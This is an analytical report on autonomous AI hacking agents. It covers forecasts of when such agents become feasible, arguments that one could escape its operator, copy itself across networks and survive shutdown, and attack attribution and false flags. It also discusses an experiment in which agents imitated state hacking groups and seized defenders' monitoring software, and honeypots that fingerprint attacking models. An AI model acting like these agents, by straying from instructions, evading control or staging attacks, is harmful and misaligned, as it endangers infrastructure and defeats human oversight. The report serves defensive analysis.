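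IAPS estimates very roughly that HACCAs could become feasible between late 2028 and mid-2030. It bases this on the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need. For hacking, Britain's AISI put this length at about 1 hour 20 minutes in 2025 and found that it doubled roughly every eight months. IAPS assumes that a HACCA would have to manage tasks of about 192 hours, or one working month. Reaching that length would take a little over seven doublings, or nearly five years, which gives the later date. The earlier date comes from the same calculation for software engineering, where the length was 6 hours 34 minutes in December 2025 and doubles every seven months.

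On this trend, AI would reach 20-hour tasks in early 2028, but hacking ability seems to be ahead of it. AISI estimates that The Last Ones, an undefended range, is about that long, and in 2026 a version of Mythos Preview already completed it in more than half its attempts. A single undefended range is a weaker test than a varied set of tasks, and a HACCA would have to succeed far more than half the time at some steps. Even so, 2030 now looks like a late estimate.

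IAPS expects the United States and China to get HACCAs first, because the earliest might cost tens of millions of dollars and need the best models. Russia, Iran, North Korea and perhaps organised criminals might follow one to three years later. A few years after that, a skilled individual might need only a few thousand dollars. IAPS calls this schedule illustrative and adds that the United States and China might decide against HACCAs if the agents proved unreliable or if rivals would soon have them too.

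The gaps could be shorter than that. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that, by most assessments, China either already has models with comparable hacking abilities or will develop them within about a year. State groups and thieves were both using ARTEX within months of its release. Running GPT-6.2 Astra against Zero Energy was also cheap, but AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, so criminals may find it harder to get such a model without safeguards than to pay to run it.

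IAPS also worries that operators could lose control of a HACCA. The agent might pursue a goal its operator didn't intend, an enemy might take it over, or several agents might interact in unexpected ways. IAPS thinks a lasting loss of control is unlikely with early HACCAs, because an agent outside its operator's control would have to pay for its own computing, keep pursuing its goals and survive its maker's attempts to stop it.

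Another danger it describes is accidental nuclear escalation. An agent sent to attack an ordinary military network could spread into systems that also serve nuclear forces, and the other side might mistake this for preparation for a first strike. Writing in Just Security, the researchers consider both dangers improbable but serious enough to prepare for.

### The argument for catastrophe

Dubber and Lazar, of the Australian National University, use the term "military AI cyber agent" (MAICA) for a fully autonomous agent that plans and carries out cyber operations. They set a high bar for "catastrophe", with the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed more than 200,000 people, near the bottom of the scale they adopt. Their argument holds only if MAICAs are feasible, states build them and aim them at infrastructure, and one escapes its operator's control and then does catastrophic damage.

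To assess feasibility, they went through the seven stages of the "cyber kill chain", the arms company Lockheed Martin's model of an attack. In 2025 they found AI tools that could work alone or nearly alone for every stage but the last, in which the attacker carries out the original goal. They argued that the main remaining task was to connect the tools.

Events since then have largely supported them. exploit_agent combined finding a flaw with exploiting it. In *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, Google describes the first attacker it had identified with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped develop. Neither case involved damage to industrial equipment, but Mythos Preview eventually completed AISI's simulated industrial range.

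Dubber and Lazar give two reasons why states would aim military AI cyber agents (MAICAs) at power, fuel and water. States could coerce others by threatening these services, and a MAICA could retaliate even after an enemy had destroyed its government, like an automatic nuclear launch system. This ability to retaliate might appeal to small states that can't afford nuclear weapons. Dubber and Lazar expect an arms race in which states field these agents before testing them properly.

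There is good evidence of rivalry but much less evidence that states are aiming agents at infrastructure. In its March 2026 strategy, the US promised to adopt agentic AI for disruption. A later Just Security article notes that a US memo on private companies' cyber operations doesn't exclude AI agents. But the state-linked groups caught using agents in 2025 and 2026 mostly wanted data and access. Some of that access could be used for later sabotage, so the evidence doesn't settle whether states are aiming agents at infrastructure.

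IAPS also doubts that hacking is much use for coercion. A state can't prove that it has agents inside an enemy's power grid without helping the enemy find them. On this view, a MAICA might be useful in a war but would be a poor way to deter one.

Dubber and Lazar worry most about an agent escaping control by accident. A robot weapon that escapes eventually runs out of fuel, but software can copy itself. They argue that an agent with copies on many networks could survive the loss of any one copy, and that defenders might never be sure they had removed them all. They concede that running a large model across scattered machines would be slow and difficult, but think a well-funded state could solve this within a few years.

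Agents strayed from their instructions in 2026, and OpenAI's models got out onto the public internet. But no known state or criminal operation involved an agent that kept itself running after its operator tried to stop it.

The claim about catastrophic damage has the least support. Dubber and Lazar cite WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-spreading programs that caused more than $14 billion of damage in 2017 even though neither could adapt. They show how far simple code can spread, but the damage was mostly financial and far less than the tsunami's. Physical destruction is harder to cause. IAPS notes that many industrial plants have mechanical safeguards, such as pressure relief valves, that software can't override. A long interruption to power or water could still kill people, so a catastrophe is possible, but there is little evidence about how likely it is.

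Dubber and Lazar criticise earlier writing about runaway AI for relying on a series of uncertain conditions, but their own argument does the same. If each of its four claims had a 70 per cent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones were true, the conclusion would have about a 24 per cent chance. That would still justify a great deal of preparation. Some of their recommendations, such as dividing networks and keeping manual controls, would also help against ordinary hackers.

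### What still prevents reliable use?

Published threat models disagree about whether agents are too brittle to run an operation alone. Dubber and Lazar argue that software can understand a network more easily than a battlefield, because network traffic follows well-specified protocols. Dotterrer and colleagues, at the US Army Cyber Institute, are more doubtful and describe three weaknesses. Agents often stopped after reaching one objective when they could have gone on to others. They could exploit a flaw that someone pointed out, but minor faults distracted them from serious ones nearby. They also needed several attempts, while a well-defended network may allow only one.

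Results from newer models have made some of this evidence out of date. Dotterrer and colleagues cite a score of zero for GPT-5.2 Codex on a test of multi-stage operations. According to TechInformed, the International AI Safety Report 2026 also found that AI couldn't reliably carry out long attacks and that agents lost track of where they were in an operation. The two Astra models' results on Zero Energy remove much of the doubt about persistence and consistency, at least when nobody is defending the network.

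It is less clear how well agents choose targets. The agents in the Cairn spree sometimes chose well, but BOSSAI's agents skipped a military base.

Dotterrer and colleagues also list skills that no current benchmark tries to measure, including weighing a result against the risk of being identified, keeping a long campaign secret, and judging when to expose a valuable tool. These skills matter much more to a spy than to someone stealing credit cards. Most of the attackers caught in 2026 relied on speed, so there is little public evidence about whether agents can be discreet.

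### Putting numbers on the risk

Murray and colleagues, led by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, modelled nine kinds of attack. For each, they estimated the expected damage per year from four factors:

expected annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

They divided each attack into steps from MITRE's catalogue of hacking techniques to estimate its chance of success. They then estimated how the factors would change if attackers had AI with particular scores on two hacking benchmarks, and used simulations to combine the uncertainties.

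A large rise in the number of breaches needn't mean an equal rise in harm. Suppose 50 gangs each make 20 attempts a year, succeed 5 per cent of the time and do $200,000 of damage per success. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If agents double both the number of attempts and the success rate, it rises to $40 million. But if the gangs also turn to smaller victims, and the average damage per success falls to $50,000, the total is $10 million again, spread over four times as many victims.

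In seven of the nine threat models, estimated damage was higher with the AI of 2025 than without AI. All four factors contributed to the increase. Neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently benefited more from AI. The estimates were much higher for AI that could reliably complete every task in the benchmarks. AI has improved so much since 2025 that these higher estimates are probably the better guide to late 2026.

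The results depend heavily on guesswork. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effects of AI for one scenario, and the researchers used language models as stand-ins for experts to produce estimates at scale. The models' probability estimates closely matched those of the human experts, but their estimates of increases in quantities such as the number of attackers were often smaller. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. Their method is more useful for locating disagreements, since two people who differ about the total can check whether they differ about the number of attackers or the damage each one does.

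### Was the NCSC's forecast wrong?

In May 2025 the NCSC judged that the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" was "unlikely to 2027" and said that skilled hackers would need to remain involved. Eighteen months later, Google announced that exploit_agent had carried out an attack with no human involvement at any stage.

Whether this counts against the forecast depends on the word "advanced", which the NCSC didn't define. exploit_agent was an advanced piece of engineering, but the attack was less impressive because it relied on flaws that developers had already fixed and left obvious traces. The NCSC had predicted attacks of this sort separately and with much more confidence, saying that AI would "almost certainly" help hackers exploit known flaws and would further shorten the few days that owners had to install a fix. It also wrote that only highly capable states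 could use AI to its full potential in "advanced cyber operations", and by that standard exploit_agent isn't a counterexample.

AISI's results on Zero Energy are a more serious challenge to the NCSC's forecast. The forecast was about the "development" of advanced attacks, and an agent that reliably gets through such a network arguably counts as that. But the network was an undefended simulation, so one could reply that no advanced attack has yet taken place.

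Even a clear counterexample wouldn't show that the NCSC had reasoned badly. On the British scale, "unlikely" means a chance of roughly 25 to 35 per cent, so about three in ten events rated "unlikely" should happen. The NCSC also warned that "technical surprise" was likely.

A series of forecasts would be a better test, but there are few to compare. In January 2024, the NCSC judged that more advanced uses of AI were unlikely before 2025. That seems to have been right, since the GTG-1002 campaign came in September 2025. The later forecast has either a few weeks or a year left, depending on whether "to 2027" includes 2027.

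### Where the threat models disagree

The threat models differ most on whether to expect a catastrophe or more of the crime and espionage that already exist. Dubber and Lazar fear a single agent that nobody controls. The NCSC expected AI to improve existing techniques and make intrusions more frequent, and CISA's account of the 2026 attacks is similar. IAPS also considers more frequent attacks the most likely future but wants governments to prepare for a catastrophe too.

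The evidence so far favours the NCSC. An agent that cut off power or water in several places, or kept operating after its maker tried to stop it, would support Dubber and Lazar. A few years without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence against them, because even if the chance of one were 2 per cent each year, there would be about an 82 per cent chance of going ten years without one.

Published threat models also differ on whether states or criminals gain more. The NCSC thought the most capable states would benefit most in advanced operations, while novices would improve "from a low base". Dubber and Lazar also focus on states, including small ones. CrowdStrike, by contrast, expects low-skilled hackers to become much more dangerous within a year. ITPro reports that the six-hour credential thief worked at a scale usually associated with larger groups. Murray and colleagues found no consistent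 pattern.

Part of this dispute is about what counts as a gain. A thief who goes from one victim a month to thirty has improved far more, in proportion, than a spy service that goes from breaching ten ministries to fifteen, but the five extra ministries may matter more. It would favour the NCSC's view if only established state groups keep getting into well-defended networks, and CrowdStrike's if lone criminals start getting into them too. Spies' successes usually stay secret for longer, so public cases will tend to make criminals look like the main beneficiaries.

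Attackers probably have the advantage for now, but it is unclear for how long. IAPS thinks AI could eventually favour defenders by finding flaws and producing safer code, after a dangerous period for organisations such as hospitals and local utilities. The NCSC expected some systems to keep pace and many to fall behind, with only a "remote chance" that everyone would have access to AI for defence by 2027.

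Dotterrer and colleagues describe a cycle that could prolong the attackers' advantage. One person can deploy an attacking agent, but a defending agent needs testing and coordination across an organisation. Organisations that don't trust their agents delay using them, so they don't get the experience needed to write good rules for them, while attackers keep using their own.

One useful measure is the number of zero-days that attackers exploit. Otto reports an average of eight a month in 2025 and 22 in August 2026. If software makers are fixing flaws faster than attackers can find new ones, this number should eventually fall, along with breaches at organisations that install updates promptly. That would support IAPS's view that the advantage is temporary. If breaches fall at large companies but not at small hospitals and utilities, that would show the NCSC was right about the divide.

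## How are attackers identified, and which clues can agents fake or erase?

Attackers may find it easier to break in than to stay anonymous afterwards. Rid and Buchanan (2014) argue in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* that a single mistake can give investigators the clue they need.

The work of attribution can be divided into three levels. At the technical level, investigators ask how the intruder got in and what the malware did. At the operational level, they combine those findings with information from outside the network and compare different explanations of the attack. At the strategic level, they ask who was responsible and why. Uncertainty usually grows from the technical level to the strategic level, because a log file can show how somebody entered a network but seldom shows the motive.

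Investigators therefore do better with a wide range of sources. In 1998, American officials discovered that foreign spies had been taking files from the Defense Department, NASA and several universities, in a campaign known as Moonlight Maze. The FBI began with the traces on the hacked computers. Defense Department investigators added intercepted communications, human sources and old overhead images of suspected buildings, which they checked for new communications equipment. According to Rid and Buchanan, the evidence from outside the hacked computers let investigators attribute the campaign to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

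### What investigators look for

Attackers need servers and internet addresses. Setting up new ones takes time and money, so attackers often reuse them, which can link two attacks. A rented server may also come with registration details and logs, and one that the attacker owns may lead investigators to a physical location. A hijacked server leads them first to its innocent owner, as it did to Karen in Lin's example.

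Analysts also check whether programs share code. Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, shared important modules with Duqu, a spying program. That code wasn't widely available, so researchers were reasonably certain that the same people had written both. Shared code is much weaker evidence when anybody can download it.

Language and working hours can suggest where attackers live. In 2014, Kaspersky, a Russian security company, exposed a spying operation called Careto. Its servers were mostly in non-Spanish-speaking countries, but the hackers had used Spanish computer settings and slang that a foreigner would be unlikely to know. In the same year, the United States charged five Chinese army officers with hacking. According to the indictment, the hackers switched off servers at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, in line with business hours in Shanghai. Rid and Buchanan consider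 both kinds of clue easy to fake, so analysts mainly use them to support other evidence.

An attacker's choice of targets can indicate a motive. Stolen credit cards suggest criminals, while an operation that became public in 2014 searched for the terms "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue". The preparation an attack required can also narrow the list of suspects. Stuxnet's makers had to test it on the type of centrifuge that Iran used, which few governments and probably no private group could have done.

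Analysts use TTPs by comparing a new attack with old ones. For example, an intruder might send a familiar style of email to junior staff and then move through the network by the same kind of remote login as in an earlier case. Many groups do each of these things, so the combination is more informative than either step alone.

Investigators can sometimes identify a hacker by name. In 2014 Nathaniel Hartley, a researcher at CrowdStrike, was following a hacker who used the name "cpyy". Registration records connected the name to a man called Chen Ping. Chen's online photo album had a folder labelled "office", with pictures of military hats and of a building that Hartley located in Shanghai, the headquarters of Unit 61486 of the Chinese army. Rid and Buchanan find this evidence convincing because several sources agree, though they note that some security companies are sceptical of research into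 online personas.

Governments can also recruit human sources and intercept calls or emails between the people who ordered an attack. Private companies rarely have such evidence. Talos points out that the organisations that do have it may be the least willing to share it, because publishing it could reveal how they got it.

Attackers also leave a trail when they move money. Most cryptocurrencies record each transaction on a public ledger called a blockchain, so anyone can follow stolen coins from one address to the next, although the ledger doesn't show who owns each address.

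Attackers' reactions to a published accusation can provide further evidence. Careto's operators shut it down within an hour of Kaspersky's report. The activity Mandiant had attributed to APT1 stopped for 41 days after publication and stayed below its usual level until nearly 160 days had passed. Rid and Buchanan suggest that a slow shutdown may mean a large bureaucracy had to approve it.

The table gives estimates of how agents affect each kind of clue. Most are inferences from the known cases, since researchers have run few experiments on the question.

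| Clue | Effect of agents | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Mostly unchanged, with some additions | Attackers still need servers, and agents also need a harness and access to a model |
| Code | Weaker | Models write new programs quickly, so a group has less reason to reuse its own |
| Language | Weaker | A model can write comments and messages in many languages, though the operator's own instructions may still be revealing |
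| Working hours | Weaker | Agents can run at any time, though people may still approve steps during office hours |
| Choice of targets | Mostly unchanged | The operator usually decides what is worth stealing, though agents sometimes pick the individual victims |
| TTPs | Weaker | Different groups' agents tend to use the same common techniques |
| Mistakes | Some lost, some added | People type fewer commands, but agents keep records that a careless operator may leave exposed |
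| Money trail | Mostly unchanged | A thief still has to turn the proceeds into money they can spend |
| Human sources | Slightly weaker | A smaller team has fewer people who could talk |
| Intercepted communications | Mostly unchanged | People still discuss orders and results, though a smaller team may discuss them less |

The more closely people supervise the agents, the more the timing of an attack reflects their working hours. GTG-1002's operators approved the important steps themselves, so their activity still followed Chinese office hours and lunch breaks. If an operator launches the agents and leaves them unsupervised, the only clue to the operator's schedule may be the start time.

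Rid and Buchanan found that most of the convincing evidence in published cases came from an operator's error or carelessness. For example, the man who ran Silk Road, an online drug market, advertised it under a username that he had used years earlier to ask for technical help. The earlier request led to an email address containing his real name. An operator who delegates the intrusion to agents has fewer chances to make mistakes during the attack. But several of the criminals described earlier left their own servers or control panels exposed, so it isn't clear whether agents reduce mistakes overall.

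Agents could also erase more evidence. Covering tracks takes time, and Rid and Buchanan describe a trade-off between stealth and speed. Agents provide cheap labour, which makes that trade-off easier for the attacker. However, an attempt to destroy evidence can itself show how much the attacker fears identification.

### The false flag at the 2018 Winter Olympics

Some attackers plant false flags, evidence meant to make the attack look like someone else's, instead of removing the real evidence. A well-documented case is Olympic Destroyer, malware that disrupted the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, in February 2018. The Games' website went down, so visitors couldn't print their tickets, and reporters at the opening ceremony lost Wi-Fi.

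Talos found clues that pointed to several possible attackers. The malware checked for a file whose name resembled those in attacks by the Lazarus Group, which analysts link to North Korea, and it wiped large files in the same unusual way as a Lazarus program. Another security company, Intezer Labs, found that 18.5 per cent of the code overlapped with a password-stealing tool of APT3, a group that analysts link to China. But APT3 had based its tool on a public program, Mimikatz, so anyone could have produced that overlap. Intezer also found a function that it had previously seen only in the malware of APT10, another group linked to China. Other features resembled NotPetya.

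These clues couldn't all point to the real culprit. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* suggested that such a mixture of code might itself be a sign of a false flag. Talos also found the evidence contradictory, and warned that the Lazarus clues were weak because descriptions of the file names and wiping method were already public.

A hidden record in Olympic Destroyer seemed to be a much stronger clue. Microsoft's programming tools add such a record to most Windows programs, listing the tools used to build them. According to SecurityWeek, Kaspersky called the record a "100% match" with one from a Lazarus program and found it nowhere else in its database.

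Kaspersky's analysts showed on Securelist, the company's research site, that the record was forged. According to the record, the program was built with Visual Studio 6, an old version of Microsoft's software, but the program contained start-up code that only the 2010 version produces. Kaspersky then found another copy of the malware, uploaded from France on the day of the attack, that had a genuine record. That copy's timestamp suggested that the attackers had built it soon after hitting hotels in Pyeongchang, and Kaspersky thinks they forgot to add the fake record in their hurry.

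The forgery required good knowledge of an obscure file format, and it would work only if an analyst found the record and trusted it. Today, a capable agent could do some of that technical work with little effort. Defenders' agents could look for inconsistencies just as easily, so it is hard to say which side would gain more. A forger still has to make the fake consistent with everything else in the program, and each extra clue adds another chance of a mismatch.

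Exposing the forgery removed one misleading clue, but identifying who had planted it took other evidence. By 26 February 2018, US intelligence sources were blaming Russian military spies, according to ITPro's *Kaspersky* (2018). In October 2020, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) announced that a grand jury had charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. The charges covered Olympic Destroyer, which had disrupted thousands of the Games' computers, and other attacks including NotPetya. An indictment is an accusation, not a verdict, but it commits a government to naming individuals.

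In SBS's *Olympics hack highlights emerging 'false flags' threat*, Kaspersky's Vitaly Kamluk says that attribution is "not just difficult, it's getting impossible". That may have been nearly true for a private company with only the malware to study, but it was too pessimistic about governments, which can draw on more kinds of sources.

### How much is a clue worth?

A perfect match is strong evidence only if other attackers would be unlikely to produce it. A likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of seeing a clue if the suspected group is responsible by the probability of seeing it if someone else is. If 60 per cent of a group's programs contain Russian comments, compared with 20 per cent of other attackers' programs, the ratio is 3. A ratio of 1 means that the clue doesn't help identify the attacker.

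To use the ratio, an analyst starts with a probability based on other information and converts it into odds. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a certain group carried out an attack, or odds of 1 to 4. The analyst then finds three clues with ratios of 5, 4 and 3. Their product is 60, so the odds become 60 to 4, or 15 to 1, and the probability rises to 94 per cent.

Now suppose that other attackers can easily imitate all three clues, which cuts the ratios to 1.5, 1.2 and 1.1. Their product is only about 2, so the odds rise to roughly 2 to 4, a probability of 33 per cent. The analyst has found the same evidence in both cases, but in the second case other attackers are more likely to leave it.

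This multiplication works only if the clues are independent once we assume who the attacker is. Among ordinary attackers, Russian comments in the code might be only weakly related to the choice of targets. But an imitator who plants one clue will probably plant the others too, because they are all part of the same disguise.

Suppose, in the same example, that the group's own attacks show the three clues 75, 80 and 60 per cent of the time, while ordinary attacks by others show them 15, 20 and 20 per cent of the time. The ratios are still 5, 4 and 3. An ordinary attack by someone else would show all three clues by coincidence only 0.6 per cent of the time.

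Next, suppose that one in twenty attacks by others imitates the group and contains all three clues. The chance of finding all three in an attack by someone else rises to about 5.6 per cent, mostly because of these imitations. The combined ratio falls from 60 to about 6.5, and the probability that the group is responsible falls from 94 to 62 per cent.

An analyst who knows about the imitators could still overstate the probability by adjusting each ratio separately and then multiplying them. This gives 89 per cent because it treats three parts of one disguise as independent clues. If the imitators always supply the whole set, the probability can never go above 83 per cent, however many matching clues the analyst finds. To go higher, the analyst needs evidence that the imitators couldn't have supplied, such as an intercepted order.

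Real investigators can't calculate such precise figures, because nobody knows how many attackers are imitators and few companies have reliable counts of how often each clue appears. Rid and Buchanan warn that formal models can give a false impression of precision and argue that no routine can fully quantify attribution. The arithmetic still helps investigators find the assumption on which a conclusion depends.

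### Can one model pose as five hacking groups?

*Synthetic APTs*, whose subtitle includes the phrase "the Collapse of TTP-Based Attribution", examines how well agents can imitate known groups. In the 20 contests described earlier, Balassone and colleagues had one model, Claude Opus 4.6, pose as five groups: Russia's APT28, APT29 and APT44, China's APT41, and the Lazarus Group, which Olympic Destroyer had also imitated.

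Only the ten attacks on the company network succeeded, though one intruder on the military network took over two machines after the defender's session had ended. The researchers compared the techniques used in the successful attacks with each group's profile in MITRE's catalogue.

| Assigned group | Observed techniques that matched its profile | Share |
|---|---|---|
| APT29 | 33 of 41 | 80 per cent |
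| APT28 | 32 of 45 | 71 per cent |
| APT41 | 27 of 42 | 64 per cent |
| APT44 | 25 of 42 | 60 per cent |
| Lazarus Group | 21 of 38 | 55 per cent |

Balassone and colleagues conclude that an analyst could plausibly mistake these imitations for the real groups, and that almost anyone with access to a model could stage a false flag. They consider this politically serious because governments rely on attribution when they impose sanctions or bring charges.

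But these percentages can't support that conclusion on their own. They measure how well an attack matched the group that the agent was imitating. Calculating a likelihood ratio would also require knowing how well the same attack matched the other four groups, which the paper doesn't report. If an attack in APT28's style matched with APT28 71 per cent of the time and with APT41 70 per cent of the time, the techniques would be very weak evidence for one group over the other.

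The paper's appendix suggests that such overlaps are large. For each of five groups, it lists the documented techniques that could occur on these networks. About a dozen techniques appear on all five lists, including ordinary steps such as logging in remotely to another machine and collecting files from it. The agents used most of these. If an attack relied only on these shared techniques, it would match all five groups perfectly, so the match could not show which group was responsible.

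The measure has another problem: well-documented groups have long profiles, so many common techniques count as a match. The share of a group's profile that the agents reproduced is much lower. Across all 20 attacks, they showed between 4 and 34 per cent of the relevant techniques. Balassone and colleagues say that the agents' behaviour bears "little resemblance" to the assigned profiles and is "too generic" to distinguish one group from another.

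A convincing imitation would lead analysts to the wrong group, while generic behaviour would leave them without an answer. In the earlier example, a false flag that nobody suspected would raise the analyst's confidence that an innocent group was responsible from 20 to 94 per cent. Generic techniques, with ratios close to 1, would leave it at about 20 per cent. The experiment provides much stronger evidence for generic behaviour than for convincing imitation.

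All 20 attacks began with scanning for systems, identifying the services they ran and guessing passwords. Agents imitating different groups behaved differently only later, and only on the company network. Even there, they often behaved alike in ways that no profile predicted. In eight of the ten successful attacks, the agents took over the defenders' monitoring software and used it to control other machines.

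That shared habit may come from the model or its harness. Every attacker used Opus 4.6 with the same harness, so the experiment can't show whether agents in general behave alike. In a preliminary check with a second harness, the researchers reproduced the characteristic techniques of APT28 and APT29 to a similar degree. They describe that harness as independently developed, but it comes from PurpleAILAB, where two of the paper's authors work.

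To check whether the disguises worked, the researchers compared the profile they had assigned to each attack with a list of the techniques used. The same model drafted that list from the logs, and a human supervisor corrected it. They didn't ask any analyst to identify the responsible group from the logs without knowing the assigned profile. The researchers also found no custom malware, encrypted control channels or attempts to destroy forensic evidence in the attacks. An analyst would look for these in a real case, and real groups in the experiment are known for some of them.

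Seven of the paper's eleven authors work at Alias Robotics, which makes the harness and the alias2-mini model used by some of the defenders. Another works at CYBER RANGES, which supplied the networks. Both companies could benefit if customers worry about AI attackers, but the paper declares no competing interests. This doesn't make the results wrong, and some are unflattering to Alias Robotics. For example, attackers took an average of 9.8 machines on the company network when alias2-mini defended it and 4.6 when Opus 4.6 did.

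A better test would give analysts unlabelled records of real attacks by several groups, mixed with imitations of those attacks, and ask them to sort the records. It should include some attackers who imitate nobody, since analysts also need to recognise when they don't have enough evidence. If experienced analysts often chose the imitated group with high confidence, the fear that false flags are easy would have good support. If they mostly gave no answer, agents would have made TTPs less useful but not misleading.

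The experiment gives analysts a good reason to rely less on evidence from the opening stages of an attack. It also suggests that defenders who stop an intruder early will struggle to identify them by their techniques, because the attacks on the military network showed too few distinctive ones. But "collapse" is too strong a word, because other evidence can make up for shared techniques, as Microsoft's attribution of the ConnectWise attack suggests.

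Analysts could use their own agents to identify attackers. *AURA* (Rani and Shukla, 2025) describes a system in which several agents search published threat reports, discard irrelevant passages and name the most likely attacker, with a written justification. The system combines TTPs with malware, tools, technical traces and dates, which should help if an imitator copies only some of them. But it chooses from a set of known groups, and its knowledge comes largely from published reports, which an imitator can also read. Mezzi and colleagues, cited by Balassone and colleagues, found that language models gave inconsistent and overconfident attributions.

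Publishing evidence makes an accusation more credible, lets other researchers improve it and helps defenders recognise the attacker, which is why Rid and Buchanan favour openness. But each published detail also becomes easier to imitate in the next attack. Investigators who keep a few reliable clues private may be better able to spot a fake, but they have to ask the public for more trust.

### The Binance theft

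Hackers stole more than $6 billion from Binance, the world's biggest cryptocurrency exchange, on about 29 October 2026. On 31 October the FBI said that North Korea was responsible, according to The Korea Times' *FBI says N. Korea responsible for over $6 bil. crypto theft* (2026). The FBI identified the operation as TraderTraitor, which an earlier warning from Japan's National Police Agency, *Alert*, describes as part of the Lazarus Group.

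Binance's chief executive, Richard Teng, said the attackers used a "self-destruct mechanism" that destroyed their tools and traces as they went (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). The company first blamed an engineer's compromised laptop and later found other points of entry. But the attackers couldn't erase the blockchains, which recorded where the coins went.

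The FBI published a list of cryptocurrency addresses that it said the group had used to hold the stolen funds, and private companies could trace the money from there. Greig reports that the analysis company Elliptic counted about 40,000 transactions through some 12,000 wallets on 11 blockchains, with the money reaching a new wallet every 25 seconds. Its co-founder Tom Robinson thought that the thieves had automated the laundering under human supervision and probably hadn't used an AI agent. The case therefore shows that investigators can identify attackers despite deleted evidence and fast automation, but not whether they could do so if an agent were imitating North Korea.

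The money trail is limited evidence of who carried out a theft. Michael Barnhart, who tracks North Korean hackers at the security company DTEX, told Greig's publication that TraderTraitor quickly passes stolen funds to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a share. People tracing the coins may therefore mistake the launderers for North Korea. Other thieves could also hire the same launderers and leave a similar trail. But Barnhart considers the speed of the handover distinctive, so a fast handover is still some evidence for TraderTraitor.

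North Korea's record is further evidence. The FBI has blamed the same group for stealing $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025 and nearly $300 million from KelpDAO in April 2026. Chainalysis, another company that traces cryptocurrency, attributes almost 90 per cent of the losses from cryptocurrency hacks in 2026 to North Korea. An analyst might therefore start with a probability well above the 20 per cent in the earlier example. If the analyst started at 70 per cent, even the three weakened clues, with their combined ratio of about 2, would raise the probability to 82 per cent.

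That starting point needs some caution. The figure of almost 90 per cent measures money lost, not the number of thefts, so a few huge cases could account for most of it. It also depends on earlier attributions, so it would repeat any mistakes in them. A group with such a reputation is also an obvious choice for a false flag. Rid and Buchanan warn that investigators tend to interpret evidence to fit their expectations.

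Investigators agreed that North Korea was behind the Binance theft, but their conclusions aren't independent, because everyone could see the same blockchains and knew the same history. According to Stone (2026), in *FBI Says North Korea's TraderTraitor Hacked Binance*, the tracing company TRM Labs had linked the theft to TraderTraitor with "high confidence" a day before the FBI did. Radcliffe, in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*, quotes Kathryn Westmore of the trade association UK Finance, who also suspected North Korea before the FBI's announcement. The FBI's judgment adds much more if it rests on evidence the others didn't have, such as intercepted messages or traces from Binance's computers.

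The public evidence is mainly the FBI's list of addresses, the transactions, and the tracing companies' descriptions of how the money moved. News accounts of the FBI's statement don't explain how the FBI connected the addresses or the break-in to North Korea. An outsider can confirm that the coins passed through those addresses, but has to rely on the FBI and the tracing companies for the claim that North Korean hackers controlled the addresses.

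## Can the model, the harness and the operator be traced?

Investigators may be able to identify the model and harness used in an attack, but that doesn't tell them who the operator is. A defender who knows the model and harness can test defences against them and watch for the same pair in other attacks. Knowing the model may also tell investigators which provider to ask about the account behind it.

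Published reports often don't identify the AI model used. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 289 attacks between January 2023 and mid-November 2026 in which there is evidence or credible suspicion that the attackers used AI. Only 119 of the entries name the model.

### Files that an attacker left exposed

Investigators can identify an attacker's software most easily from the attacker's own files. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* covers one such case, which Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published on 30 July 2026. A Chinese-speaking hacker was directing an agent through the messaging app Telegram. In response to a command, the agent shared the hacker's whole home folder over the internet. Unit 42 found session logs and configuration files there showing that the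 agent was a DeepSeek model running in Hermes Agent, an open-source harness.

The files also helped separate the agent's work from the hacker's. The agent chose targets and looked for flaws in them on its own, but didn't fully compromise any target. Working by hand, the hacker stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems.

Unit 42 used different evidence to trace the hacker to Zhuhai, in southern China, citing the hacker's activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It describes the hacker as an opportunist and names no sponsor.

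The hacker had also tried Western models through an intermediary. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules, and that it had disabled an account it believes was part of the campaign before Unit 42 shared its findings. OpenAI had therefore noticed part of the operation without seeing the exposed files.

### Which model is attacking?

Most victims never see an attacker's files and have to infer the model from the activity on their own systems. *Say Shibboleth* describes a way to make that activity more revealing. Dario Pasquini and colleagues built honeypots, decoy systems that attract attackers and record what they do. These decoys seemed to hold something valuable, such as credentials for electricity substation systems, but an agent had to supply information to get it. One decoy requested the model's name while setting up a connection, then required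 short pieces of writing, such as a risk assessment, before releasing the credentials.

Pasquini and colleagues call each point where the attacker has to supply something a gate. They measure how well a gate g separates different attackers with this formula:

δ(g) = E[TV(g(A_c), g(A_c′))], for c ≠ c′

Here, c and c′ are two different configurations, each a particular model in a particular harness. A_c is an attacker with configuration c, and g(A_c) is the set of answers it might give at the gate, with the probability of each. TV is the total variation distance, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and E is the average over all pairs of configurations. The result is 0 if every configuration gives the same answers with the same probabilities, and 1 if no two configurations ever give the same answer.

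Suppose a form asks whether a change is routine or urgent. One model answers "routine" 80 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent. The total variation distance between them is half the sum of the differences in how often they give each answer, or (0.5 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.5. If the two models are equally likely to have been used in the attack, a defender who sees one answer can guess the right model 75 per cent of the time.

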